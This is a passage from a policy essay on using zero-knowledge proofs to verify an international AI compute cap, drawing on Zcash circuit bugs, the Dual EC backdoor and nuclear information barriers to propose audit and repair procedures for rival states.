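This is a much smaller task than it is for Orchard. The Orchard circuit has to enforce rules about keys, addresses, nullifiers, encrypted values and membership of a large tree, with curve arithmetic throughout. The cap circuit only hashes three short inputs, checks ranges and adds. Blockstream's *What the Zcash Orchard Bug Reveals About Verifiable Supply* argues that a missing constraint is easier to overlook in a wider implementation, which also favors the cap circuit. Officials without training in cryptography could read the cap circuit's specification and ask what each sentence means.

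SHA-256 would be the largest part of the proof, and others have already verified similar circuits. According to Axiom's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*, Lean proofs show that the hash circuits of OpenVM, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, compute the right result for every input and omit no necessary constraint. Two consultants from zkSecurity (2026) then spent two weeks reviewing a version of OpenVM that came with theorems about the extracted constraints. Treaty parties could likewise use a formal proof for the circuit and auditors for the specification and everything around it.

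The cap theorem would leave several layers unproved:

| Layer | Covered by the cap theorem? | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit constraints | Yes | zkSecurity's Orchard proof and Axiom's hash proofs |
| Step from source code to constraints | Only if a tool extracts the constraints | Nethermind's tools for Plonky3 and Halo 2 |
| Mathematics of the proof system | No | Dalal's experiment with VEIL |
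| Verifier program | No | Lean proofs for parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero |
| Surrounding code | No | A proposed project for Zebra |
| Truth of the compute figures | No | None, because this requires inspection |

The parties should derive the verifying key from the same extracted constraints that they prove correct. Otherwise they could prove one circuit correct and load the key for another.

The verifier program is harder to formally verify than the circuit, especially for a STARK, but engineers in an Ethereum Foundation project have proved parts of working software correct. These include the folding step of FRI in Plonky3 and the Merkle path check in RISC Zero, a system for proving program runs. A treaty needs a proof that the complete verifier runs every check, hashes every value and uses the correct key.

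*Grant Application*, a proposal on the Zcash forum, offers to verify parts of the surrounding code for $30,000 over four weeks, with at least 18 theorems about Zebra's arithmetic and how it reads data. Some would show that no input can crash the code. One of the bugs that Sol reported in April let anyone crash both zcashd and Zebra with a single transaction. A state that could crash its rivals' verifier programs in this way could delay the check of its own proof.

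Proving what the chips did during training, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, would need a virtual machine and therefore a far larger verification. The Ethereum Foundation discusses an announcement that Lean proofs now check the core of SP1, another such machine, against the official description of its instruction set. It notes that proving even a weaker statement with extra assumptions helps, because reviewers can then concentrate on what the proof leaves out. In Jolt, Nexus and the other virtual machines with values missing from the hash, the part left out would have been the verifier program, so even a perfect proof of every instruction circuit would not have revealed those flaws.

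## How could rival states check proof software together?

Audits and formal proofs help only if the people doing them report what they find. Under a compute treaty, many of the best reviewers would work for governments that might later want to exceed the cap. Such a government could keep a flaw it finds secret, or plant one while helping to write the software. The states can guard against much of this if each writes its own verifier program from a shared public specification and no single state chooses the parameters.

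### What a flaw is worth to a state

A missing constraint in the cap circuit is useless to a state that stays under the cap. The state cannot use the flaw to learn rivals' figures or, because forged proofs look like honest ones, to find out who is cheating. Reporting the flaw would stop any rival that had also found it from exploiting it. Silence helps a state only if it wants to cheat, or wants to be able to cheat in case it comes to believe that others are doing so. A nervous government could easily persuade itself that it needs that option, and nobody could prove later that it had known about the flaw.

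Anyone who notices a missing constraint can exploit it, so a state that plants one risks helping its rivals. A public number with a secret behind it that only the planter knows is safer for the planter, because others can study the number for years and still be unable to exploit it. The best documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that relied on two suspicious curve points.

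### Dual EC

At each step, the generator multiplies both points, P and Q, by a secret number s. It outputs the product with Q, minus a few bits, and uses the product with P as the next secret number. Suppose that, modulo 97, Q hides 10 and P hides 70, so P = 7·Q. If s is 4, the output hides 40, and the next secret number comes from 4 · 70 = 280, or 86. Someone who knows the 7 can multiply the output by it, get the same 280, and predict every later output.

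In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe tests of this attack on encrypted web connections. Nobody has published the actual number that links P and Q, so the testers put their own points into four software libraries. On a small cluster, recovering the generator's state took at most about two seconds for one RSA Security library. It took up to three hours for Microsoft's library when the attacker saw only one connection.

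The same could happen under a treaty. If a state used such a generator for its web traffic and then for the random numbers in its commitments, a rival that knew the link could predict those numbers and find the 310 by trying every figure from 0 to 1,000.

Suspicion arose early, inside the standards process. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST, the US standards agency, asked Don Johnson, a colleague who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where its constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. An attacker would need that private key. Another way of generating Q would have made such a key very hard to know, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected it and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

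Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005. According to Bernstein and colleagues, they apparently did not tell the committee drafting the standard, and the company applied for related patents. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the committee about the attack that year. NIST approved the generator anyway in June 2006, and Ferguson and Dan Shumow publicly described the attack in August 2007. NIST then wrote to a critic that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard.

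Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, attribute the failure partly to the question NIST asked. NIST looked for evidence that somebody had corrupted the generator and found none, but it did not ask whether somebody could have. The NSA had also first taken the generator to ANSI and ISO, two standards bodies where few academic cryptographers take part. Although NIST's text explained how users could generate their own points, only products with the NSA's points could get government certification.

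In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents about an NSA program to weaken encryption. Within days, NIST advised against using the Dual EC generator. It removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. In its notice of the final removal, NIST mentioned only concerns that the generator "might contain a weakness".

Part of the case against Dual EC is still unproved. The first newspaper reports did not name the generator, although the details pointed to it. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt such a slow generator. That is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report that the agency paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a product. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* quotes the NSA's research director, Michael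 Wertheimer, who later called the failure to drop support for Dual EC "regrettable". It also reports that the NSA refused to cooperate when NIST looked into the origin of the points. Project Bullrun, a website that documents the affair, does not try to settle whether the generator was created with a back door.

The evidence of intent looks strong, but states in a treaty could not wait for such evidence, because almost nine years passed between Kelsey's question and NIST's warning. They should reject any parameter that could hide a secret, even if nobody suspects the state that proposed it.

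Whoever plants a backdoor can also lose control of it. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that in 2012 a group linked to the Chinese government changed the Dual EC parameters in network equipment made by the American company Juniper. Anyone who knew how the new parameters were related could then read the encrypted traffic. An intruder could likewise replace a constant in a copy of a treaty's verifier program that is already in use. Each state should therefore recompute the parameters every quarter on the machine that runs the verifier.

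### Instruments that neither side trusts

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector can measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds part of a warhead, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector, a device that processes the data and shows only whether the object passed or failed. The inspector has to trust this machine, which the host may control. Alexander Glaser, who studies nuclear verification at Princeton, warns in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host with that much control "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

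Specialists divide the problem into authentication, which assures the inspecting side that the displayed result is genuine, and certification, which assures the host that the machine does not leak classified information. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) sets out both requirements, and slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory make the same division.

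Soundness and zero knowledge give the two sides of a proof the same assurances that an information barrier is meant to give. But an information barrier is one machine that has to satisfy both sides, while a proof system has two programs. The declaring state can own the prover program, which handles its secrets, and the other states can own the verifier program, whose result they rely on.

The Trilateral Initiative was the first large attempt to build such a machine. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how the agency could inspect material from nuclear weapons without learning secrets. Their experts agreed on requirements for a device that combined neutron and gamma-ray measurements behind an information barrier. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, notes that the parties were not legally committed to the scheme.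 *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP, reports the view that the project had shown such inspections to be possible, but new governments in Washington and Moscow ended it in 2002. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, when there was no longer an agreement under which to use it.

Britain and Norway tested their own devices in exercises where Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear state and British officials played the inspectors. The UK government (2010) reports that the two countries first tried two prototypes in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. According to Hoibraten (2011), each country had built one of them to a jointly agreed design, using cheap commercial parts and keeping everything as simple as possible. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*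 reports that by 2015 the partners had also run six exercises with university participants from countries including Russia and the United States. The two countries were still studying how to build equipment that both sides could trust.

Problems between people can also undermine confidence in the system. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, confusion and friction soon developed between the people playing host and monitor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The states in a compute treaty should rehearse a full quarter with invented figures before they rely on the system.

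Hidden switches are hard to rule out in modern electronics. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a low-cost device that compares an object's radiation with a template from a trusted reference item. Its designers meant it for experiments, not for inspecting classified objects. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) proposes a barrier based on the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The chip's designers had no reason to sabotage warhead inspections decades later, but the host could still swap the chip or tamper with the parts around it. Kütt and Glaser write that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system.

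Proof software is easier to check than a warhead detector. An inspector measures a warhead once, in a room the host controls, and cannot take the warhead home to repeat the measurement. Any state can copy a proof file and check it again on an old computer, a new one or one borrowed from a neutral country. If a hidden switch in one machine changed the result, that result would differ from the others.

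### A procedure for proof software

No treaty has used a procedure like the one below. Most of its steps adapt something governments or programmers have done or proposed in other fields, and the rest are inferred.

| Step | Closest precedent | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Joint public specification | NIST's open competitions for encryption standards | Rival states write it together |
| Parameters from public randomness | The rejected proposal for Dual EC | All states supply the randomness |
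| A separate verifier program in each state | British and Norwegian prototypes built to one design | Each state writes its own code |
| Builds that match bit for bit | Some open-source software | Use between governments |
| Agreed test proofs | Reference materials for warhead detectors | Deliberate forgeries in the test set |
| Random selection of machines | None in the cases above | The whole step |
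| Controlled updates | Russian checks of US inspection equipment | The same waiting period for software |

The specification would state the rule in ordinary language and then as equations. It would also settle every detail that two programmers might handle differently, such as the order of bytes in the file, the numbers the verifier must reject and the values that go into each hash. It should be free to download, which would avoid the closed process that helped Dual EC. After Dual EC, NIST decided to accept proposed changes only in writing and to name any agency that helped design a standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked NIST to record the reason for each feature as well. The treaty's drafters could adopt both practices, so that a reviewer who found an odd constant would know which state had proposed it and why.

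Neutral parameters are hard to choose. Hashing a public phrase into a curve point prevents anyone from knowing a link between two points. But Kostyuk and Landau mention a subtler risk, that whoever supplies a curve may know of a weakness, undiscovered by anyone else, in a whole class of curves. If one curve in a million were weak, a state choosing the phrase could try millions of phrases until one produced a weak curve. The states should therefore agree on the method first, then replace the phrase with a random number they generate jointly, as they would the challenges for a live proof. If a state refused to reveal its part, the states would record the refusal and start a new round.

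A STARK needs no elliptic curve, but it depends on a hash function, and the NSA designed one option, SHA-256. Its constants come from the square and cube roots of small primes, which leaves little room to hide a weakness in them. A wary rival might still prefer SHA-3, which came out of an open competition. The states could commit to each figure twice, once with each function, and have the circuit check that both commitments contain the same figure. A state would then have to break both functions to open the pair to a different figure. But a spy could learn the figure by breaking either one, so using both makes sense only if the states fear forgery more than exposure.

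Each state would then write its own verifier program from the specification, without copying another state's code. A flaw planted in one program would fool only the state that used it. The Zcash network had this protection against two of its bugs, because one of its two programs would have rejected blocks that the other accepted. Separate programs do not help if the specification omits a check, since every team would omit it too. The states should therefore focus the formal proofs and the best reviewers on the specification.

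If one state's program rejects a proof that the others accept, the states can run the programs side by side and find the first step where they differ. At that step, either one program doesn't follow the specification or the specification is ambiguous.

The declaring state should also write its own prover program, because one supplied by a rival could leak a secret figure inside a valid proof. A figure from 0 to 1,000 fits in ten bits, so the program could try different random masks, about a thousand on average, until the last ten bits of the proof file matched an encrypted copy of the figure. The rival could decrypt those bits, but they would look random to anyone without the key.

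Some states will use another state's or group's verifier, and they need to know that the program they run was built from the source code that reviewers read. Peter Todd found this link missing in Zcash's 2016 ceremony. In a reproducible build, two parties who compile the same code get identical files, which they can confirm by comparing hashes. This takes care, because compilers often write the date or a folder name into their output. If both parties use the same rigged compiler, their files will still match, so the states should also compile the code with an unrelated compiler and compare the two programs' verdicts.

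The states should test the programs on valid proofs and on forgeries that a correct verifier rejects. A useful forgery fails exactly one check, whereas almost any program rejects a randomly damaged file. For example, a verifier accepts the forged total of 90 for two facilities that used 60 and 70 units only if it leaves the prover's first value out of its hash. The test set should contain one such forgery for every check in the specification. Each state should also prepare some forgeries in secret, publish only their hash, and reveal them after all the programs are final, so that no programmer can write code just to pass them.

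Tests of proof software are more realistic than tests of warhead detectors, because invented compute figures go through the same circuit as real ones. Warhead inspectors have to test their detectors with unclassified reference materials, which may differ a lot from the real objects.

The states could also estimate how many flaws their reviewers have missed. Suppose two teams examine the software separately and submit sealed lists at the same time. One lists 12 flaws and the other 10, and 8 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 flaws, or two thirds. If its 10 flaws are also two thirds of the total, there are about 15 in all. The lists contain 14 different flaws, so both teams missed about one. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find and either may be withholding one.

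Random selection of machines matters when states must share equipment, for example when inspectors watch a state open a commitment. Suppose the host supplies 20 identical laptops. The inspectors pick ten at random to take apart at home and use one of the other ten, also chosen at random. If the host had rigged one laptop, there would be a one in twenty chance that the inspectors used it. Rigging more laptops would not improve the host's odds, because the inspectors would be more likely to take a rigged one home. The method works only if taking a laptop apart would reveal the change, and the difficulty of detecting such changes led Kütt and Glaser to old processors.

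Updates need the same scrutiny as the first version. In 2007, NIST added a step to Dual EC, officially to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues show that the extra step also repaired the back door, which had often failed when users mixed in fresh input. They also found that one government-certified library failed its own self-test whenever it was set to use Dual EC, so certification did not guarantee that the software ran.

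When the United States introduced new inspection equipment under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, Russia examined it for 30 days, according to Sandia Lab News. A compute treaty could give its members the same amount of time to study the changed code, rerun the tests and recompute the verifying key. If proofs were due quarterly, the review would fit between two deadlines.

### Handling a flaw before the repair

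Publishing the code would help honest outsiders more than cheats. Every party to the treaty needs the specification and the circuit to check proofs, so the governments most likely to exploit a flaw would have them anyway. Keeping the code secret would mainly exclude academics and students, who have no compute to hide. Researchers found the flaws in Switzerland's voting system because the law required its code to be published.

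The states could also pay a bounty for flaws. They would publish three commitments and their contents (310, 240 and 860 units), then pay anyone who submits an accepted proof that falsely shows the total is at most 1,000. Every state could check the submitted proof itself, so no committee would have to judge the claim. But a government that wanted a secret advantage in AI could outbid any prize, and FoomCash's $500,000 bounty went unclaimed for eight months despite an easy flaw. The states should therefore also pay reviewers for their time.

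The treaty should oblige states to report any flaw they find. Nobody could enforce this reliably, but it would help officials who want to report a flaw argue against an intelligence service that wants to keep it secret. A state that reports late should face no penalty if it proves its old statements again under the repaired software. Otherwise a government that had kept a flaw secret for a year would have a reason never to report it.

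The Zcash company kept its first flaw secret for eight months among four people who trusted one another. Rival states have no such group, and a government that learned of a flaw first would have time to use it. Whoever finds a flaw should therefore report it to every state at the same time.

Suppose the quarter ends on 31 March, proofs are due on 30 April, and a team reports a flaw on 20 April with a forged proof about the three test commitments. Every state runs its verifier on the forged proof. If the verifiers accept it, the flaw is real and the states stop accepting proofs that day. The commitments to the real figures are still due on 30 April, so no state can use the delay to revise its numbers. The programmers correct the software by 10 May, the states check the change for 30 days, and in June they submit new proofs for this quarter and every earlier one that the flaw affected. If the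 flaw is in the commitments themselves, the states must also replace those, and old figures lose much of their value as evidence.

A state that wanted to escape its obligations might repeatedly report imaginary flaws, so the system should stop immediately only when someone demonstrates a flaw with a forged proof. For any other suspected flaw, the states should hold a review with a deadline while proofs continue. They would also warn other users of the same software before publishing details.

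### Cost, expertise and closed code

Cost is a minor objection. NIST's entire Computer Security Division, which does much more than run competitions, had a budget of about $32 million in 2021, according to Kostyuk and Landau. Time is a bigger problem. NIST held the first conference of its competition for a new encryption standard in 1998 and published the standard in 2001, without needing rival governments to agree. Treaty negotiators could save years by choosing an existing proof system and negotiating only the circuit and the parameters.

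Unequal expertise is harder to fix. NIST had no cryptographers in 1973, when it first asked for an encryption standard, and only four when it approved Dual EC. In a draft of the related ANSI standard, Kelsey marked the section on such generators as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys". A small state that relies on an ally's experts would be in the same position. NIST has since more than tripled its cryptography staff, and it hosts visiting researchers, some of them paid by foreign governments. The treaty's members could similarly fund a team of specialists from countries outside the agreement to advise any member that asks. A small state could also run verifiers written by two rivals and accept a proof only if both did.

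Some governments will refuse to publish their code, but most of it can stay secret. Only the specification, the circuit and the parameters have to be open to everyone. A classified prover program harms nobody else, because soundness does not depend on it. A classified verifier is also acceptable if its owner uses it only for its own information. An accusation against another state should count only if a public program gives the same verdict, since otherwise a state could invent a rejection.

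A state may also refuse cryptography because it is foreign. Kostyuk and Landau report that cryptographers widely distrust standards from Chinese and Russian agencies, and that China has started its own competition for quantum-resistant algorithms. If Beijing insisted on a Chinese hash function, the paired commitments could include it alongside an American or European one. Each side would then have a function it trusts to prevent forgery, but it would also have to trust the other side's function to keep its own figures secret.

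## What would expose a cap violation that a false proof had hidden?

Only evidence from outside the proof could expose the violation, because a forged proof can look exactly like an honest one. For a compute cap, most of that evidence would be physical, such as the number of chips a state has and the power they draw. Zcash likewise relies on outside evidence, a public count of the coins entering and leaving each private pool. This count, called the turnstile, limits how much a counterfeiter can take out.

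### What Zcash's turnstile can show

Zcash hides the amounts of payments inside its private pools but reveals the amounts of payments into and out of them. *Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019) defines a pool's balance as everything that has entered it minus everything that has left, and requires every computer on the network to reject a block that would make a balance negative. Bowe and Hopwood proposed this rule about three weeks after the Zcash company disclosed its first counterfeiting flaw. Before the rule, anyone could have calculated the balances, but the software would have accepted a withdrawal larger than a pool's balance, and undoing it might have meant reversing part of the blockchain.

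A month later, *Disabling Addition of New Value to the Sprout Chain Value Pool* (Hopwood, 2019) proposed closing Zcash's first pool, Sprout, to new money. An attacker could exploit a flaw in either the old design or the newer one, so running both was riskier than running one. The proposal required the public amount entering Sprout to be zero in every transaction. The circuit stayed the same, so Zcash needed no new setup ceremony. Owners could still withdraw their coins, but the total they took out would be public. The rule took effect with the Canopy upgrade in November 2020, but Sprout still held some coins more than five years later. A later draft by Hopwood, *Disallow version 4 transactions*, would ban the only transaction format that can spend those coins.

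Zcash treated Orchard the same way in July 2026, when the Ironwood upgrade made it withdrawal-only and opened a new pool. No transaction may bring net new money into Orchard, but owners can still withdraw to public addresses and rearrange their notes inside the pool, according to the Zcash Foundation's *orchard_value_balance_non_negative*, which documents the check in the Zebra program. The turnstile counts withdrawals to both public addresses and Ironwood. By the Foundation's account, two other sources overstate the restrictions. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* states that money can leave Orchard only for Ironwood, and Galaxy Research, part of a cryptocurrency investment company, reports that Orchard no longer accepts internal transfers.

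Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC at the upgrade. Two days later, Galaxy Research counted about 410,000 ZEC in Ironwood and 3.29 million still in Orchard. The latest figure, from CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026), is that Ironwood held about 85% of all privately held ZEC by 26 November. The other 15% includes roughly 400,000 ZEC in Sapling, the second pool, according to The Block's *The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens* (2026). If the private pools still held about 4.2 million ZEC in total, as they did in July, roughly 200,000 ZEC would have remained in Orchard.

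The migration percentage does not measure whether the supply is correct. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that the limit on withdrawals applied from the first day, however many people had moved their coins, and that some coins will never move because their owners have lost the keys. MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports that Zooko Wilcox saw the upgrade's main purpose as letting anyone check the current supply, not proving whether counterfeiting had ever happened.

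Orchard could empty without a shortfall even if somebody had used the flaw, although Galaxy Research argues that this outcome would prove nobody ever had. Suppose a forger withdrew 60 false coins and honest owners lost the keys to 60 real ones. The pool would empty exactly, without the network ever refusing a withdrawal. A refused withdrawal, however, would be strong evidence that somebody had created false coins.

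The Zcash turnstile cannot distinguish counterfeit coins from genuine ones, so a forger who moves counterfeit coins out early still takes honest users' money. This contradicts ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?*, which says that genuine coins will migrate and counterfeit ones will be left behind.

Theft is even harder to see, because the total does not change when a thief spends somebody else's note. OSV's advisory says the rightful owner can notice, since the network will reject their own attempt to spend the note, but this may look like an ordinary theft of their key. A compute violation has no such victim, because the other states hold nothing that would stop working if a rival broke the cap.

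### A ceiling on compute

Compute has no public ledger, and nobody deposits it before using it. The closest thing to a deposit is the chip. A state has to obtain chips before it can compute, and a given number of chips can do only so many operations:

> most operations possible = chips × operations per second × seconds in the quarter

Suppose the declaring state has 100,000 chips that each do 2×10^15 operations a second. In ninety days (7,776,000 seconds), they could do about 1.6×10^27 operations, or 1,555 units. The cap is 1,000 units, so a forged proof could hide up to 555 units of excess. A state with 50,000 such chips could do only 778 units, so it could not break the cap, whether or not its proof was valid. A state would need about 64,300 chips to reach the cap.

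So the other states need to worry about forged proofs only from states above that line. Like the turnstile, the ceiling limits how much a cheat can gain, but it does not show whether anyone cheated.

The turnstile is exact, but the ceiling depends on a rate that the parties could dispute. An Nvidia H100 does about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 2×10^15 with 8-bit numbers. If the treaty counts only 16-bit operations, a state with 100,000 H100s can do at most 778 units, so it needs no proof. If the treaty also counts 8-bit operations, the same state can exceed the cap by more than half. The parties should use the highest rate that each chip can reach in any format the treaty counts, because an average from real workloads would let an unusually efficient state exceed the cap unnoticed.

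### Chips, power and visits

A proof of the cap commits the state only to having used no more than 1,000 units, not to a specific total such as 940. To contradict it, outside observers need evidence that the total went over the cap. If the state has 100,000 chips, rivals would have to show that the chips averaged more than 64% of their maximum speed over the whole quarter.

**Counting chips.** Few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales and customs records can give a first estimate of how many a state has, which inspectors can compare with the chips they find. The dangerous error is an undercount. A state that declares 50,000 chips needs another 14,300 to break the cap, which would fit in about 200 racks of 72 chips each. It could buy them through front companies, or its companies could rent them in a country outside the treaty. It could also use consumer graphics cards if the treaty leaves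 those out. An overcount, which could happen if the records still include broken chips, only raises the estimate of how much computing the state could do. This would not make a compliant state look guilty, but it could lead to unnecessary checks.

**Measuring power.** An H100 needs roughly 1,400 watts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, running 64,300 chips would take 90 megawatts, so a state whose data centers drew less than that on average could not have broken the cap.

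The estimate also depends on which chips the state has. An average of 80 megawatts would be enough for at most 57,000 chips at full speed, or 889 units. If the state had newer chips that reached the same speed on 1,000 watts, those 80 megawatts could run 80,000 chips, or 1,244 units. Chips often do more operations per watt below their top speed, so a ceiling calculated from the manufacturer's maximum power can also be too low. A state could also hide part of the supply by running its own gas turbines, which do not appear on the grid's meters.

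A high power reading proves much less than a low one. Suppose the state's third facility has 60,000 of the 100,000 chips, so it could do at most 933 units. It did 860 but committed to 390, and its meter shows full power, 84 megawatts, for the whole quarter. The state can say that its chips were drawing power while they waited for data from memory, which would be hard to refute because chip utilization varies so much between workloads. If the meter had averaged 36 megawatts, the facility could have done at most about 400 units, which would support the 390 it committed to.

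Inspectors who visit a site can check serial numbers, identify the chip types and look for power lines that bypass the meter. But they can visit only sites they know about, and a host with advance notice can move equipment. A hidden site with 14,300 chips would draw about 20 megawatts. Its power lines and cooling equipment might show up in satellite photographs, but the operator could place the site beside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

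Inspectors could also reduce the amount of computing the state is able to do. If the state agreed to switch off 40,000 of its 100,000 chips and let inspectors seal them, the other 60,000 could do at most 933 units. To break the cap, the state would have to secretly run more than 4,300 of the sealed chips, which is over a tenth of them. If broken seals were detectable, inspectors who checked 30 sealed chips at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that had been run. If they weren't, the state could avoid detection by switching the chips off before each visit.

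The state would lose a lot of computation by sealing chips, because chips rarely run at full speed. If its chips average half their maximum, 100,000 of them do 778 units, which is allowed, but 60,000 do only 467. A compliant state would want to use a proof mainly to avoid that loss. But sealing might be acceptable for a few weeks in an emergency. Zcash froze Orchard while its programmers repaired the circuit, and states could similarly seal some of their chips if somebody found a flaw in the proof software, then release them once everybody had submitted valid proofs under the repaired version.

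Small violations would probably escape all of these checks. A state that used 1,050 units would be 5% over the cap, well within the error of any power estimate. If the parties believe that only large excesses are dangerous, they can accept this. Otherwise they have to rely on the proof and the commitments to catch an excess of a few percent.

### Two proofs of the same figures

If the states require two proofs of each declaration, such as a STARK and a Bulletproof, both proofs have to use the same commitments. Otherwise a state could base one proof on its true figures and the other on invented ones.

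If each system had a one in ten chance of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be one in a hundred. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working without cooperating, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defense decision. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

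Different proof programs have also had similar flaws. The Penumbra and Orchard circuits both lacked a constraint at the same step, and six virtual machines all left values out of the Fiat–Shamir hash.

A cheating state could fool two proof systems without finding a flaw they share. Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same input, which matter when a missile defense system takes a vote among several programs. A forger chooses its own inputs, so it can use a different flaw in each system, such as a missing range check in the first verifier and a missing hash value in the second. The relevant probability is therefore that each system has some flaw. Since 21 of the 27 student programs failed at least once, two picked at random would both have had a fault about 60% of the time. Professional programs with formal proofs should do much better, but the parties should not trust an estimate made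 by multiplying two small probabilities.

They should also check that the two systems are separate. Toolkits often let programmers use one circuit with several proof systems. Snarkjs, for example, can make either a Groth16 or a PLONK proof from the same Circom circuit. If that circuit lacked a constraint, the state could forge both proofs with the same false witness. Two teams therefore need to write separate circuits, in different languages and with different compilers. The circuits will still share the treaty's text, the specification and the hash function in the commitments, so a mistake in any of those would make both proofs unreliable.

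The second proof increases the privacy risk, because the state has to trust two prover programs with its figures and a leak in either would reveal them.

### Proving old declarations again

If someone finds a flaw after twenty states have each submitted quarterly proofs for three years, the states will have 240 old declarations to prove again under the repaired software.

Zakura, a Zcash development team, has described a similar plan for Sapling. The team considers it highly speculative that anyone could break the pairings behind Sapling's proofs, The Block reports. If that happened, attackers could forge proofs, but the cryptography that protects users' keys and the records of their coins would still hold. Developers could therefore attach a new proof system to the old records so that owners could recover their money. Zcash would have to freeze Sapling before an attack, because forged payments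 would mix false records with the real ones.

This last problem would not arise if each quarter's declaration stood alone, because a forged proof for March would not alter the commitments for June. But if states could carry unused allowance into the next quarter, as some might want, one forged proof would affect every later declaration, and the parties would have to redo the whole chain in order.

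For a proof of a sum, the records are three figures and three random numbers, about 100 bytes per quarter, so a state can keep copies in several places. If it claimed to have lost all of them, the other states would have good reason to suspect fraud. The treaty could require each state to deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral country and keep the key itself. A state could still claim to have lost the key, but it could no longer claim that the records had burned. If proofs covered training steps as well, states would have to keep far larger logs, and a claim that some were missing would be more believable.

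During the repair, a state that used Pedersen commitments could give its rivals some assurance without a new proof system. Adding the three commitments gives a commitment to the total, and the state could reveal that total, 940, along with the sum of the three random numbers. Rivals would learn the total but none of the separate figures. They would have to trust that no figure was negative, since the broken range check could no longer rule that out. Hash commitments cannot be added in this way, so a state that used SHA-256 would have to wait for the repair or open its commitments.

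Stored records are also a risk to their owner. A spy who stole one small file would learn every figure since the treaty began, so the states should agree on when they can destroy the oldest records.

### Opening some commitments at random

The parties could also pick a few commitments each quarter and ask the state to open them. They would have to choose after the state had published its commitments, using a jointly generated random number that no state could predict.

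Opening one of the three commitments at random would expose a facility with a negative value one time in three. With a new random choice each quarter, a state that did this for a year would have a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of escaping detection.

Opening a true figure can also expose a forged proof. Suppose the state committed honestly to 310, 240 and 860, then forged the proof that they totaled no more than 1,000. If the 860 is opened, a valid proof would mean that the other two facilities used at most 140 units between them. Those facilities have 40,000 chips, which can do 622 units, so meter readings showing that they were busy all quarter would be hard to reconcile with the proof. If the 240 is opened instead, the rivals learn almost nothing about the fraud.

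The table compares the three measures. Except in the last row, it assumes that the state committed to its true figures.

| Flaw | Second proof system | Proving again after a repair | Random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state has one system's setup secret, or one circuit lacks a constraint | Blocks the forgery | Exposes it once somebody finds the flaw | May expose it with physical evidence |
| Both circuits follow a faulty specification | No help | Exposes it once the states correct the specification | May expose it with physical evidence |
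| The state can open its commitments to other figures | No help | No help | No help |
| The state committed to false figures | No help | No help | Gives inspectors a figure to check |

A forger who can open a commitment to two different values defeats all three measures. Even a repaired proof system would accept the false figures, and inspectors would see whatever the state chose to show them. The commitments therefore need the most conservative design of any part of the system.

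### False figures

The last row of the table describes the easiest way to cheat, since a state that commits to 390 units instead of 860 needs no flaw in a proof system. Two proof systems would both accept the false figures, and the state could prove its claim again after any software repair. A forged proof is useful only if a device or an inspector ties the commitments to what the chips did, so that the state cannot lie about the figures.

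Committing more often would make lying harder, but a careful lie could still escape detection. Suppose each facility committed every day, making 270 commitments per quarter, and the parties opened ten at random. If the third facility hid 470 units by reporting zero on 50 of its 90 days, there would be an 88% chance of opening at least one of those days, and a meter reading of 84 megawatts would contradict the report of zero. The facility could instead cut each day's figure by 55%. Every opened figure from that facility would then be false, but each could be explained by chips waiting for data, so the inspectors would again be arguing about utilization.

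To settle that argument, somebody has to measure operations as they happen. Counters inside the chips could sign their readings, and the circuit could check the signatures before adding the numbers. The other states would then have to trust the chip maker and hope that the state holding the chips could not extract a signing key. Recording the traffic between machines, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for training runs, removes the need to trust the chips but requires recorders that both sides trust. Neither method covers a hidden facility without counters or recorders, which only chip records, power lines, satellite photographs or an insider could reveal.

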